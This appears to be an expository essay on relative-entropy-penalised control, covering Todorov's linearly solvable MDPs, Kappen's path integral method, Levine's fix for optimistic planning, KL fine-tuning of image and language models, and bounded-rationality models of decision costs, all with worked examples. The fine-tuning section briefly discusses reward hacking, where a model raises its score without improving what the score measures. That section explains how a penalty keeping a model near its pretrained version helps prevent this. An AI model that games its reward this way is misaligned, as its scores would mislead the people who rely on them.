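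The match is only approximate when time steps have finite length. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (Ito and Kashima, 2022) points out that a controller acting before the noise arrives cannot change the variance of the next state. In the systems it analyses, an exactly linear equation would require the controller to know the noise in advance. The paper recovers exact linearity by using a reference system that receives random inputs in place of control inputs, and the optimal controller for that problem has to randomise.

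The logarithmic substitution is much older than the LMDP. Kappen traces it to Schrödinger, and its first use in control theory to a 1978 paper by Wendell Fleming. In *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes*, Fleming and Mitter (1982) used it to convert a linear equation from filtering, the estimation of a hidden state from noisy measurements, into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of a control problem. According to *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022), the relative-entropy interpretation of that control problem came later, from Mitter and Newton in 2003. Kappen instead started from the control problem, linearised it and showed how to solve it by simulation. Todorov acknowledges the earlier work for problems with a fixed duration or a goal state, but claims that the average-cost and discounted forms in continuous time are new, as are all the discrete-time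 results.

### Solving the equation by simulation

By the Feynman–Kac theorem, z(x) in continuous time is also an average of exp(−total cost) over uncontrolled runs, where the total includes any final cost. Kappen describes this average using particles that move under drift and noise alone, each disappearing at a rate equal to the state cost at its current position. The desirability of the starting point is the fraction of particles that survive, with each survivor weighted by exp(−final cost).

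This gives a way to find the best push without solving a differential equation:

1. Simulate many runs from the current state with no control, and record the first random kick in each.
2. Add up the costs along each run and weight the run by exp(−cost).
3. Average the weights to estimate z, and take −log z for the cost-to-go.
4. Average the first kicks using these weights, and divide by the length of the time step to get the push.
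5. Apply the push for one step, then repeat from the new state.

Suppose σ is 1, the time step is 0.1, and four runs have first kicks of 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.5, with total costs of 1, 3, 0.5 and 4. Their weights are 0.368, 0.050, 0.607 and 0.018. The ordinary average of the kicks is zero, but the weighted average is 0.32, because the runs that happened to have low costs began with positive kicks. Dividing by the time step gives an estimated push of 3.2. The average weight is 0.261, so the estimated cost-to-go is 1.34. A reliable estimate needs far more than four runs, but the arithmetic is the same.

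The method needs only simulated runs and their costs, so it avoids the grid of states that makes the differential equation unmanageable in high dimensions. The costs also need not be smooth. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the method from Kappen's paper to robot learning, and then to model predictive path integral control, which replans repeatedly over a moving time window.

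### When good runs are too rare

Simulation fails if the passive dynamics almost never produce a good run. In Kappen's test, a particle travels at constant speed towards a wall with two gaps while noise pushes it sideways. It reaches the wall after one unit of time and stops after two. The final cost is ½x², where x is its final distance from the centre line. The gaps run from −6 to −4 and from 6 to 8, but the sideways noise has a standard deviation of only 1 by the time the particle reaches the wall.

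An uncontrolled particle that starts at the centre gets through a gap about three times in 100,000. Even then, the run counts for little unless the particle drifts back towards the centre, because with the penalty coefficient Kappen used, ending one unit away reduces the run's weight to less than 1%. His plain simulation's estimates of the cost-to-go were off by up to about 6 for some starting points, even with 100,000 runs.

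The larger the penalty needed to guarantee an outcome, the harder that outcome is to sample. If the smallest penalty that guarantees an outcome is 20 nats, the outcome occurs by default about once in 485 million runs, so a plain simulation would almost never produce it. The method works best for tasks that the system sometimes accomplishes by chance.

Importance sampling helps by simulating a guided system and correcting the weights for the guidance. Kappen first found the optimal noiseless path through each gap, then simulated noisy runs around those paths. With only 100 runs per starting point, the largest error was about 0.1. The improvement depends on already having a rough idea of the solution.

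In a second version of the problem, noise changes the best strategy. Two narrow gaps lie at +1 and −1, and the particle has time T left before it reaches them. With a noise variance of 1 per unit time, the optimal push at position x is (tanh(x/T) − x)/T. At x = 0.1, the push is −0.025 (towards the middle) when T = 2 and 0.19 (towards the gap at +1) when T = 0.5. Without noise, the controller would head for the nearer gap from the start, but with noise it waits because random motion may carry the particle towards either gap and an early push might have to be undone.

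### The car on a hill

If a problem has only a few variables, a computer can divide the state space into a grid and solve the linear equation on the grid, without simulation. Todorov tested this method on a car that moves along a curved road under gravity. The controller sets the car's acceleration along the road, and the goal is to reach a parking place at low speed.

He approximated the continuous problem both as an LMDP and as an ordinary decision process. Repeated multiplication solved the LMDP about 10 times faster than policy iteration solved the ordinary version, and about 100 times faster than value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the costs settle. All three methods produced controllers that performed equally well.

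This is better evidence for the LMDP than the comparison with Q-learning, because quadratic effort is a standard cost for a vehicle and the two approximations were equally accurate. But the car has only two state variables, position and velocity. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the car and 10²⁴ for a system with twelve variables, and even a linear equation of that size is too large to solve.

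### Control as estimation

The link with filtering also lets us treat a control problem as an estimation problem. In a smoothing problem, an observer tries to infer the path of a hidden system from a complete record of noisy measurements. The inference uses the probability of all the later measurements given the present state. Todorov proved that this probability obeys the same equation as z if exp(−q(x)) is taken as the probability of the measurement made in state x.

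Suppose the three-state chain, where each step costs 1, has an alarm that stays silent with probability exp(−1) = 0.368 at each step. An uncontrolled walker starting from state 2 has probability 0.192 of reaching the goal without setting off the alarm, which equals z₂. Given that the alarm stayed silent, the probability that the walker stepped forward from state 2 is 0.96, the same as under optimal control.

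Decades earlier, Rudolf Kalman had described a duality between control and estimation for linear systems, in which the curvature of the cost-to-go corresponds to the uncertainty of an estimate. Todorov argued that this duality could not extend to nonlinear systems, and that the curvature should instead correspond to the inverse of the uncertainty. His duality covers only control problems with a relative-entropy cost, so estimation algorithms can solve these problems but not control problems in general.

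### Fine-tuning image generators

A diffusion model creates an image by gradually removing random noise, with a neural network supplying the drift. Image generation is therefore a noisy continuous system, and the pretrained model can be treated as its passive dynamics. In *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) add a control to the drift and maximise the reward of the finished image minus half the integral of the squared control. By Girsanov's theorem, the expected penalty equals the relative entropy between the fine-tuned and pretrained generation processes.

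The ideal result is the pretrained model's distribution over images, tilted by the reward. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original also helps prevent reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Bergmeister and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5M to compose objects correctly, render text and match human preferences. On these tasks, their method reached the best reward of the competing method Flow-GRPO in 50, 48 and 34 times fewer training steps, respectively. They report no reward hacking or visible loss of quality, and attribute this to the pull towards the pretrained model. High reward alone would not rule out reward hacking, since hacking also produces high reward. To save computation, the method ignores how control applied now affects later control costs. Its solution therefore generally only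 approximates the ideal tilted distribution, and is closest to it when rewards are small.

A penalty on the whole generation process can also fail to produce the intended distribution because the controller acts only after the initial noise is drawn. Suppose two starting points are equally likely. One leads to a good image 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the reward gives a good image nine times the weight of a bad one. Tilting the overall distribution by these weights would raise the share of good images from 50% to 90%. Tilting separately from each starting point gives 98.8% and 50%, an average of about 74%.

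In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) identified this bias and proved that a particular noise schedule removes it. The schedule adds enough noise during generation to make the final image independent of the starting point. If generation is noiseless, the starting point fully determines the image, and fine-tuning in this form has no effect.

The penalty also covers changes to the generation process that don't show in the finished image. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that the relative entropy between generation processes is an upper bound on the relative entropy between their final images. By the chain rule, the gap is the relative entropy of the routes given the final image. With the corrected noise schedule, the gap is zero at the optimum, because the best process changes how likely each image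 is but not the distribution of routes to it.

Many current image generators run without noise, so the relative entropy between two such processes is infinite whenever their paths differ. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) therefore treats fine-tuning as a control problem without noise, and considers other penalties on the size of the control, including powers other than the square. Such a penalty can keep the model near its starting point, but it doesn't measure how improbable the new behaviour would have been under the default policy.

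## Agents that choose actions, not transition probabilities

The agent in Todorov's discrete problem can, in his words, "reshape the dynamics in any way it wishes", as long as it accepts the penalty. Most real agents have far less freedom. A ship's captain can choose a rudder angle, but the wind and waves also affect where the ship goes, and the captain's choice doesn't change the chance of a storm.

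Todorov acknowledged the limitation that the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. In continuous time, this means that noise may act only where the control forces do, and in discrete time it excludes chance events that the agent cannot influence. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback-Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) gives the example of wind on a moving vehicle. If the default dynamics include the wind, the optimal solution changes the wind along with the steering. Similarly, an LMDP agent facing an even chance of a storm could reduce that chance to zero, which would add only 0.693 nats of relative entropy.

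The assumption holds in deterministic environments, as Esterhuysen and Jonsson noted. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) reads the agent's chosen distribution either as the agent's own dynamics or as a random choice among actions, each of which always has the same result. On a grid where "left" always moves the agent left, choosing the probability of each next square is the same as choosing the probability of each move. Jonsson and Gómez describe LMDPs as replacing deterministic policies over random actions with random policies over deterministic actions.

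When actions have random results, the agent can reach only mixtures of the distributions its actions produce. The operator of the broken machine from the earlier example can set the hourly chance of recovery anywhere from 0.2 (always waiting) to 0.8 (always repairing). If the chance under the tilted distribution is 0.9, no policy can produce it, so the derivation of the linear equation fails at the step that sets the remaining relative entropy to zero.

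### Embedding ordinary decision problems

Todorov proposed a way to apply his method to such problems anyway. Start with an ordinary decision process in which action a in state x has transition probabilities p̃(x′|x,a) and a known cost. Then invent passive dynamics p and state costs q for which every original action has its original cost:

q(x) + KL( p̃(·|x,a) || p(·|x) ) = cost(x,a).

Expanding the relative entropy shows that this is linear in the unknowns q(x) and log p(x′|x). Writing c(x′) for q(x) − log p(x′|x), we get

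Σ p̃(x′|x,a) c(x′) = cost(x,a) − Σ p̃(x′|x,a) log p̃(x′|x,a),

with one equation per action and known quantities on the right. After solving for c, we find q from the requirement that p sums to one, which gives q(x) = −log Σ exp(−c(x′)).

For the broken machine, waiting costs 1 and repairing costs 2. The two equations give c = 2.83 for recovery and 1.17 for staying broken, so q is 0.994 and the invented passive dynamics recover with probability 0.159. Solving the resulting LMDP gives a total cost of 2.46, against the true minimum of 2.5. Its optimal recovery probability is 0.69, which neither action provides. Todorov's last step replaces each such choice with the nearest real action, which here is repairing, the best action.

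The estimate is slightly too low because the embedded agent can do everything the operator can, at the same cost, and can also choose probabilities that the operator cannot. Todorov compares the method to linear programming relaxation, which tackles a problem about whole numbers by first allowing fractions.

He tested it on a larger machine-repair problem. The machine's wear is a number from 1 to 100, and the problem lasts 50 time steps, each costing 0.02 times the wear. If the operator does nothing, the wear stays the same or rises by up to 8 with probability 0.9, and falls by 1 to 9 with probability 0.1. The operator can buy between 0 and 9 units of repair at 0.1 each. Each unit shifts the distribution one place towards less wear, and probability that falls off one end re-enters at the other.

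Across the 5,000 combinations of wear and time, the approximate and exact costs-to-go agreed with an R² of 0.993. In simulation, the policy from the embedding performed 0.9% worse than the optimal policy. A random policy performed 64% worse, which shows that the choice of repairs mattered.

This is a good result on one problem, and Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. The problem also suits the method, because all ten actions produce shifted copies of one distribution, so the repairs act on the same randomness that wears the machine out. A harder test would include chance events that no action can influence. If a state offers only one action, the embedding equation holds when p is that action's distribution and q is its cost. The embedded agent can then change those probabilities for a penalty, although the real agent has no choice.

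### Paying for luck

Suppose a lottery ticket pays 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, and that nobody can influence the draw. Its expected value is 0.1. An agent that treats the draw as a transition it can alter, with β = 1, values the ticket at

log( 0.01 e¹⁰ + 0.99 ) ≈ 5.4.

The agent plans as though it could raise the chance of winning to 99.6% for a penalty of 4.56 nats, so it values the ticket at 9.96 − 4.56 = 5.40. It therefore turns down a sure payment of 1 in favour of a ticket whose expected payoff is 0.1. It makes this mistake whenever β is below about 2.6. A higher β increases the penalty for assuming better odds, and at β = 10 the agent values the ticket at only 0.17.

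The same error makes the agent underweight rare disasters. Suppose an action gains 2 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01, so its true average is −8.02. The agent values it at 1.99 because it expects to rule out the loss for a penalty of 0.01 nats. The valuation would be the same if the loss were a billion.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this optimism to treating control as Bayesian inference. A "success" event at each step corresponds to the silent alarm in the three-state chain, and the agent infers which actions it would have taken if every step had been a success. A high-reward run must come from good actions if their results are deterministic. But if the results are partly random, the run may have come from good luck, so conditioning on success changes the inferred transition probabilities as well as the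 inferred actions.

Levine describes the result as risk-seeking because a single excellent outcome can dominate the value of an action even if terrible outcomes are far more likely. In effect, the agent assumes it can control the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for changing either. Ito and Kashima found that, in continuous systems, this freedom requires knowing the noise in advance. Their finding points to the same mistake, since an agent that knew the draw in advance could win almost every time.

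### Penalising only the actions

Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed. The agent may change its policy π(a|s), but the next state always follows the true probabilities p(s′|s,a). With a base policy π0 as the reference, the penalty then applies only to the agent's choice of actions.

To derive the new Bellman equation, write r(s,a) for the reward, V(s) for the highest expected total of reward minus penalty from state s, and W(s,a) = r(s,a) + E V(s′) for the value of taking action a. The expectation is over the true dynamics. The agent solves

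V(s) = max over π of Σ π(a|s) [ W(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) ].

As in the LMDP, the optimum is the tilted distribution, here π0(a|s) exp(W(s,a)/β) rescaled to sum to one. The agent can always choose it because it controls its own actions. Substituting it into the sum leaves

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp( ( r(s,a) + E V(s′) ) / β ).

Levine uses a uniform base policy, which makes the penalty equivalent to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. He notes that this loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other base policy.

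The optimistic equation differs from the repaired one only in that it averages exp(V(s′)/β) over the possible next states, while the repaired equation averages V(s′) and then exponentiates. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the optimistic value is never lower than the repaired one. The two values are equal if, for each action, all possible next states have the same value.

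An agent with β = 1 has a base policy that picks a lottery ticket or a sure payment of 1 with equal probability. Under the optimistic equation, it picks the ticket 98.8% of the time and its average payoff is 0.11. Under the repaired equation, it picks the ticket 28.9% of the time and its average payoff is 0.74. It still picks the ticket sometimes because always taking the sure payment would add more relative entropy than the extra winnings justify.

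Optimism can also make an agent too passive. Suppose the base policy repairs the broken machine in one hour out of ten, and β is again 1. The optimistic agent expects a total cost of 2.25, but no operator can get below 2.5, even without the relative entropy penalty. Because the agent counts on the machine recovering by luck, it repairs the machine in only 10.6% of broken hours, and its actual total, including relative entropy, is 4.20. The agent that follows the corrected equation repairs the machine in 28.9% of broken hours and both expects and achieves a total of 3.82.

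### What happens to linearity

With Z(s) = exp(V(s)/β), the repaired equation becomes

Z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) exp( E log Z(s′) ).

The last factor is the geometric mean of Z over the possible next states, while the sum over actions is an ordinary weighted average. The geometric mean is not linear in Z, so the agent can no longer find its policy by solving one linear system.

This also explains why discounting makes the equation nonlinear. Levine points out that a discount factor γ is equivalent to a probability 1 − γ of ending at each step with no further reward. The agent cannot influence that probability, so it too enters through a geometric mean. Ending has Z = 1, so the geometric mean of Z(s′) with weight γ and 1 with weight 1 − γ is Z(s′) to the power γ. This is the same nonlinear term that appears in discounted LMDPs.

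The problem can still be solved by iteration. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells et al., 2025) gives the standard proof that, with discount factor γ and finitely many states and actions, repeated substitution evaluates any fixed policy, and each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, a thousand repetitions reduce the error to at most about 0.004% of its starting size. The agent can then improve the policy by tilting and evaluate it again. Todorov's linear equation avoided this kind of loop.

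Control theorists have made a similar repair by splitting the state. *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes* (2016) separates "nurture", the components the controller can manipulate, from "nature", such as the weather, whose transition probabilities stay fixed. If the two parts move independently given the current state, the fixed probabilities cancel in the relative entropy and the agent tilts only the probabilities of its own part. Bušić and Meyn's later method solves a family of constrained problems, indexed by the weight on the reward. At a weight of zero, the solution is the default behaviour. They report that the method is also practical for unconstrained problems.

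### Text generation as an exact case

If every action has a certain result, the geometric mean covers a single next state and the equation is linear again:

Z(s) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) Z(s′).

Text generation fits this exactly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Brown and colleagues treat the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so each action has only one possible result. The reward comes at the end, when a separate model scores the complete answer, so Z for a finished answer is exp(score/β). Working backwards from finished answers gives Z for a prompt as the average of exp(score/β) over the answers that the base model would write.

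In an example with two-token answers and β = 1, a good answer scores 2 and a bad one scores 0. The base model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and it gives a good answer with probability 0.2 after A and 0.6 after B. Z is therefore 2.28 after A, 4.83 after B and 2.53 for the prompt. The best policy starts with B 19% of the time, and gives a good answer with probability 0.65 after A and 0.92 after B. In total, 70% of its answers are good, compared with 24% of the base model's. Tilting complete answers gives the same 70%, since 0.24e² / (0.24e² + 0.76) = 0.70.

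The chain rule applies here too, so a penalty on each token is equivalent to a penalty on the complete answer when there is no discounting, as Brown and colleagues note. In the example, the first token contributes 0.037 nats and the second 0.433, for a total of 0.470.

Linearity does not make the equation easy to solve at full size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can tabulate Z. Brown and colleagues instead rearrange the tilted policy to express the value of an action in terms of the policy itself:

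W(s,a) = V(s) + β log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ).

A network that outputs token probabilities and an estimate of V therefore also supplies action values, and their algorithm trains those values directly.

The fit is exact only while the model produces all the new text. If a user replies halfway through, or the model runs a web search, the next state depends on something other than the model's choice. A planner that kept using the linear equation would then count on helpful replies and lucky search results, like the lottery player.

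### Relative entropy of actions and outcomes

The penalty applies to actions, but their total relative entropy also limits how far the outcomes can change, because it is an upper bound on the relative entropy of any outcome.

Let y be any feature of a run, such as its final state or whether a disaster occurred. By the chain rule, we can split the relative entropy between complete runs into a part for y and a part for everything else given y:

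KL(P(run) || Q(run)) = KL(P(y) || Q(y)) + E_P[ KL( P(run|y) || Q(run|y) ) ].

The last term is never negative. If the agent and the base policy act in the same environment from the same starting state, splitting the runs by time step instead leaves only the action terms. Combining the two gives

KL(P(y) || Q(y)) ≤ E_P[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) || π0(·|sₜ) ) ].

Randomness in the environment can make the gap between the two sides large. If the base policy repairs the machine in one hour out of ten, always repairing it adds a penalty of 2.30 nats per broken hour. This raises the machine's hourly chance of recovery from 0.26 to 0.8, a relative entropy of only 0.64 nats. The rest of the penalty is for changes in behaviour that can't be detected from the machine's next state, because the machine can recover with or without a repair.

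The gap can equal the whole penalty. If two doors lead to the same room and the base policy uses them equally often, always taking the left door adds 0.693 nats to the penalty without changing where the agent ends up. Similarly, a language model incurs a penalty for always choosing one of two phrasings that mean the same thing. The total penalty therefore limits how much the distribution of outcomes can change, but a large penalty is not evidence of a large change.

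### How small steps add up

The limit depends on the sum over the whole run, and a sum of tiny amounts can be large. Imagine a walker who tosses a coin before every step and goes right on heads and left on tails. By default the coin is fair. If the walker raises the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.55, each toss adds

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 = 0.005 nats.

An observer would need roughly 600 tosses to collect 20-to-1 evidence that the coin is biased. After 1,000 tosses the walker has accumulated 5 nats and is, on average, 100 steps to the right of the start. That is about three standard deviations from the average position under a fair coin, where the standard deviation is 31.6 steps. A walker with a fair coin gets that far to the right in fewer than one run in a thousand, while the biased walker does so about half the time.

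With either coin, all routes to a given final position are equally likely, so the relative entropy is 5 nats whether it is measured over actions or over final positions.

If the probability of heads is ½ + ε for a small ε, the relative entropy is about 2ε² per toss, and after n tosses the average position has shifted by 2ε√n standard deviations. The total relative entropy is therefore half the square of the shift, as it was for a steady push in continuous time. A cap on each toss does not limit the shift, because the walker can keep tossing. At 0.005 nats per toss, a million tosses put the walker 100 standard deviations from the default, with a total of about 5,000 nats. A cap of 5 nats on the whole run limits the average shift to about three standard deviations, however long the run lasts. For a language model, 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

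Raising β, the penalty weight on departures from the default policy, slows this drift but does not stop it. If the walker gains 0.1 for each step to the right and loses 0.1 for each step to the left, the best probability of heads is 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.505 at β = 10. At β = 10, the walker needs 100,000 tosses instead of 1,000 to get three standard deviations away, by which time it is 1,000 steps from the start.

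## The penalty as a cost of decision-making in bounded agents

So far the relative-entropy penalty has represented physical effort or a designer's wish to keep an agent near its default, but it can also represent the effort of thinking. Research on bounded rationality studies how agents decide with limited time, memory or computing power, and one branch of it uses the same formula as Todorov's control problem.

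Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope fleeing a predator. If it compared every possible route first, it would probably be eaten. In their model, Q is what the agent would do before deliberating and P is what it does afterwards. The agent maximises the same objective as before, E_P[U] − β KL(P||Q), which they call a free energy because the same expression appears in physics. The randomness in behaviour comes from the agent's own limits, rather than from the passive dynamics of the environment as in Todorov's problem, so behaviour stays random even if the result of every action is certain.

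### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and Braun treat deliberation as narrowing a set of possibilities B down to a smaller set A, and make three assumptions about what this costs:

- The cost depends only on the probability of A given B.
- Narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing all at once.
- Narrowing to a less probable set costs more.

If f(p) is the cost of narrowing to a set of probability p, the second assumption requires f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). For example, narrowing to a set of probability 1/8 is the same as halving three times, so its cost must be three times that of halving once. The only functions that satisfy this equation and increase as p falls are f(p) = −β log p, where β is positive.

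The first assumption is the most questionable, because it makes the cost independent of what the possibilities are and of how the agent finds the right one.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument from sets to distributions. The options can be pictured as lottery tickets in a drum, each marked with one option, in the proportions given by Q. Deliberation removes some tickets and leaves the rest in the proportions P. The cost of this narrowing is −β log of the share of tickets that remain, which is the sum of two terms. The first is β KL(P||Q). The second is the average, over the agent's final choices, of −β log of the share of the chosen option's tickets that remain.

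Ortega and colleagues then define an option's utility as the negative of its cost in the first part, plus a constant. An option has high utility if deliberation keeps most of its tickets. Minimising the total cost is the same as maximising E_P[U] − β KL(P||Q). Utility and search cost share a unit by definition, so the derivation doesn't show that an agent whose preferences come from elsewhere must lose a fixed amount of utility per nat of deliberation.

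Ortega and Braun also offer a physical argument. Squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature T takes kT ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat. Setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position fixes information in the same way, but it takes more work per nat, and the amount differs for each. This suggests that the penalty should be logarithmic, but it doesn't determine β.

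### A choice between three routes

Suppose the antelope can run across a plain, along a riverbank or into a thicket. By habit it would pick these with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their utilities today are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. The tilted distribution gives the plain a probability of 0.22, the riverbank 0.17 and the thicket 0.62.

The average utility is then 2.02 and the relative entropy is 0.84 nats, for a net value of 1.18. Acting on habit gives a utility of 0.5 with no penalty. Always running into the thicket gives a utility of 3 but has a relative entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for a net value of 0.70.

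When β is zero, deliberation carries no penalty and the agent always takes the best option. As β grows without limit, the penalty outweighs any gain from deliberating, and the agent falls back on its default policy, Q. The net value falls from the highest utility, 3, towards the average utility under Q, 0.5. Ortega and Braun call this net value the certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that is worth as much to the agent as facing the choice.

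### Drawing until something is good enough

The agent can produce the tilted distribution without calculating it. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure known in statistics as rejection sampling:

1. Draw an option from Q.
2. Accept it with probability exp((U − Umax)/β), where Umax is the highest utility on offer.
3. If the option fails, return to step 1.

With β = 1, the antelope always accepts the thicket when it comes up, accepts the riverbank with probability exp(−2) = 0.135 and accepts the plain with probability exp(−3) = 0.050. A single draw therefore ends the search with probability

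0.7 × 0.050 + 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.162,

and the search takes 1/0.162 = 6.18 draws on average. The thicket accounts for 0.1 of that 0.162, or 62%, exactly as the tilted distribution requires. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Probability of thicket | Average utility | Relative entropy (nats) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 1.28 |
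| 1 | 0.62 | 2.02 | 0.84 | 6.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.88 | 2.01 | 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 10.00 |

An agent of this kind settles for an option that is good enough, without ranking the alternatives. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. The agent can also inspect many options in parallel and return any that pass.

The average number of draws equals the largest ratio of P to Q over all the options, while relative entropy is the average log ratio. Relative entropy is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of the average number of draws, rather than a measure of it. At β = 1, the average number of draws is 6.18, whose logarithm is 1.82, while the relative entropy is 0.84. The difference of 0.98 is the average shortfall in utility, 3 − 2.02, divided by β.

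The number of draws depends on how much default probability the good options have, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies with a uniform Q and with utilities between 0 and 1 set to the squares of evenly spaced numbers. In this set-up, the acceptance rule with β = 0.02 needs about 99 draws and reaches an average utility of 0.98. With β = 0.002, it needs about 999 draws and reaches 0.998. Ten times as many draws reduce the shortfall from the maximum utility by nine-tenths, so each extra draw adds less than the one before.

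The procedure requires the agent to know Umax or an upper bound on it, but an agent that doesn't yet know its options often won't know how good the best one is. A guess below Umax distorts the distribution, while a guess that is too high by d leaves the distribution correct but multiplies the number of draws by exp(d/β). If the antelope aims for a utility of 5 when the best route offers 3, it needs about 46 draws at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same mistake multiplies the number of draws by about 485 million.

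An agent that decided when to stop by working out the ideal balance between utility and thinking would be solving a harder problem than the one it started with. That reasoning would also use resources, which the agent would have to account for in turn, and so on. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent cannot reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and the balance exists only in an observer's description. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) likewise describes interrupted planning that looks, from outside, as if the agent were optimising the free energy. But step 2 of the sampling procedure contains β, so an agent that follows it literally needs some mechanism to set β in advance.

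### Chance, friends and enemies

Plans with several steps include events that the agent doesn't choose. Ortega and Braun therefore give each point in a decision tree its own β. For the agent's own choices, β is positive and reflects the agent's resources. For chance events, β is infinite, which leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the agent doesn't make the lottery player's mistake of planning to be lucky.

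A negative β describes a distrustful agent, which evaluates an event as if an opponent could shift the event's probabilities, with a penalty to the opponent of |β| per nat. The earlier lottery ticket, which an optimist with β = 1 values at 5.4, is worth 0.01 to a pessimist with β = −1, a tenth of its expected value. As a negative β approaches zero, the agent assumes the worst outcome, just as a chess program assumes its opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

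Ortega and colleagues apply this to the Ellsberg paradox. A person wins $100 for drawing a black ball from one of two boxes, one with known proportions of black and white and one with unknown proportions. Most people choose the known box. Most also choose it if white wins instead, and no single belief about the unknown box can explain both choices. Suppose a person thinks the unknown box is equally likely to be all black or all white, and has a β of −100 dollars per nat. A bet on that box is then worth $38 whichever colour wins, while a bet on a known half-and-half box is worth $50.

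### One default for many situations

An agent seldom has a separate habit for every situation it meets. Suppose it faces situation s with probability p(s), responds with P(a|s), and has a single default Q for all of them. Write P̄(a) for how often it takes action a overall. The average penalty, in nats, is

Σ p(s) KL( P(·|s) || Q ) = Σ p(s) KL( P(·|s) || P̄ ) + KL( P̄ || Q ).

The last term is zero if Q equals P̄, so the best default for a given policy is the agent's own average behaviour. The remaining term is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much an observer can learn about the situation from the agent's action.

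Suppose it rains on 20% of days and a commuter makes the right decision about an umbrella 90% of the time, whether or not it rains. Against a 50/50 default, the average penalty is 0.368 nats. If the default is instead the commuter's overall rate of carrying an umbrella, 26% of days, the average penalty is 0.248 nats.

A bounded agent can adjust its responses and its default together. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and β is 0.5, a commuter who chooses both optimally carries an umbrella on 47% of rainy days and 1.6% of dry ones. If β is above 0.72, the optimal choice is never to carry one, so the commuter has no reason to check the weather.

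Economists call this rational inattention. In the early 2000s, Christopher Sims proposed that people can process only limited information, and that economic models should limit the mutual information between the state of the world and people's actions. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that when this mutual information carries a cost, choices follow the logit formula, a standard model of consumer choice, with each option weighted by how often the consumer picks it on average. This is the tilted distribution with P̄ as the reference. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani applied information theory to an agent's whole cycle of observation and action. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) uses the simpler version, in which relative entropy from a prior measures the cost of acquiring information.

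With a fixed default, an agent incurs a penalty whenever its behaviour departs from that default. If the default is optimised instead, the penalty is the mutual information between situation and action, so the agent incurs it only for responding differently to different situations, and an agent that always takes the same unusual action incurs none.

### Evidence from people and rats

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, used Todorov's equations as a model of the brain. They compared simulations with published data and ran no new experiments. They justify the penalty differently from Ortega and Braun. They suggest that the brain's goal is to maximise reward alone, but that this is hard to compute because the best action now depends on the best actions later. Penalising departures from a default policy makes the equations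 linear, so planning takes far less work, but the resulting policy only approximates the one that maximises reward alone.

The approximation is often good. On decision trees seven levels deep with random costs, the model's average cost was close to the true optimum. In a maze of 100 squares, it found the shortest path between every pair of locations.

Piray and Daw's model can also replan. In one earlier experiment, people learned a three-stage task and then discovered a large reward at an end point they had previously avoided. Many changed their first move, although they had never followed that route to the new reward. A rival model, the successor representation, stores how often the agent's current policy will visit each later state. It fails here because the old policy never went to that end point. Piray and Daw's model succeeds with either a uniform or a trained default policy. But *Humans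 rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* points out that such experiments test each person once, so they describe average behaviour and reveal little about individuals.

Recordings from rats give some indirect support. Grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves, changed their pattern when walls forced rats to run back and forth through a hairpin maze, but not when rats learned to run the same route in an open box. A stored map that depends on a fixed default policy would behave like this, whereas a map of the animal's current habits would change in both cases.

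The closest test of the penalty itself is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour and have to name the ink colour. Reading is the more practised response, so Piray and Daw gave colour naming a default probability of only 0.2. If a correct answer is worth 2, an error is worth 0 and β is 1, the tilted distribution gives colour naming a probability of 0.65. Raising the reward to 4 increases that to 0.93. In data from 20 people, errors were also rarer on trials where a correct answer could earn money.

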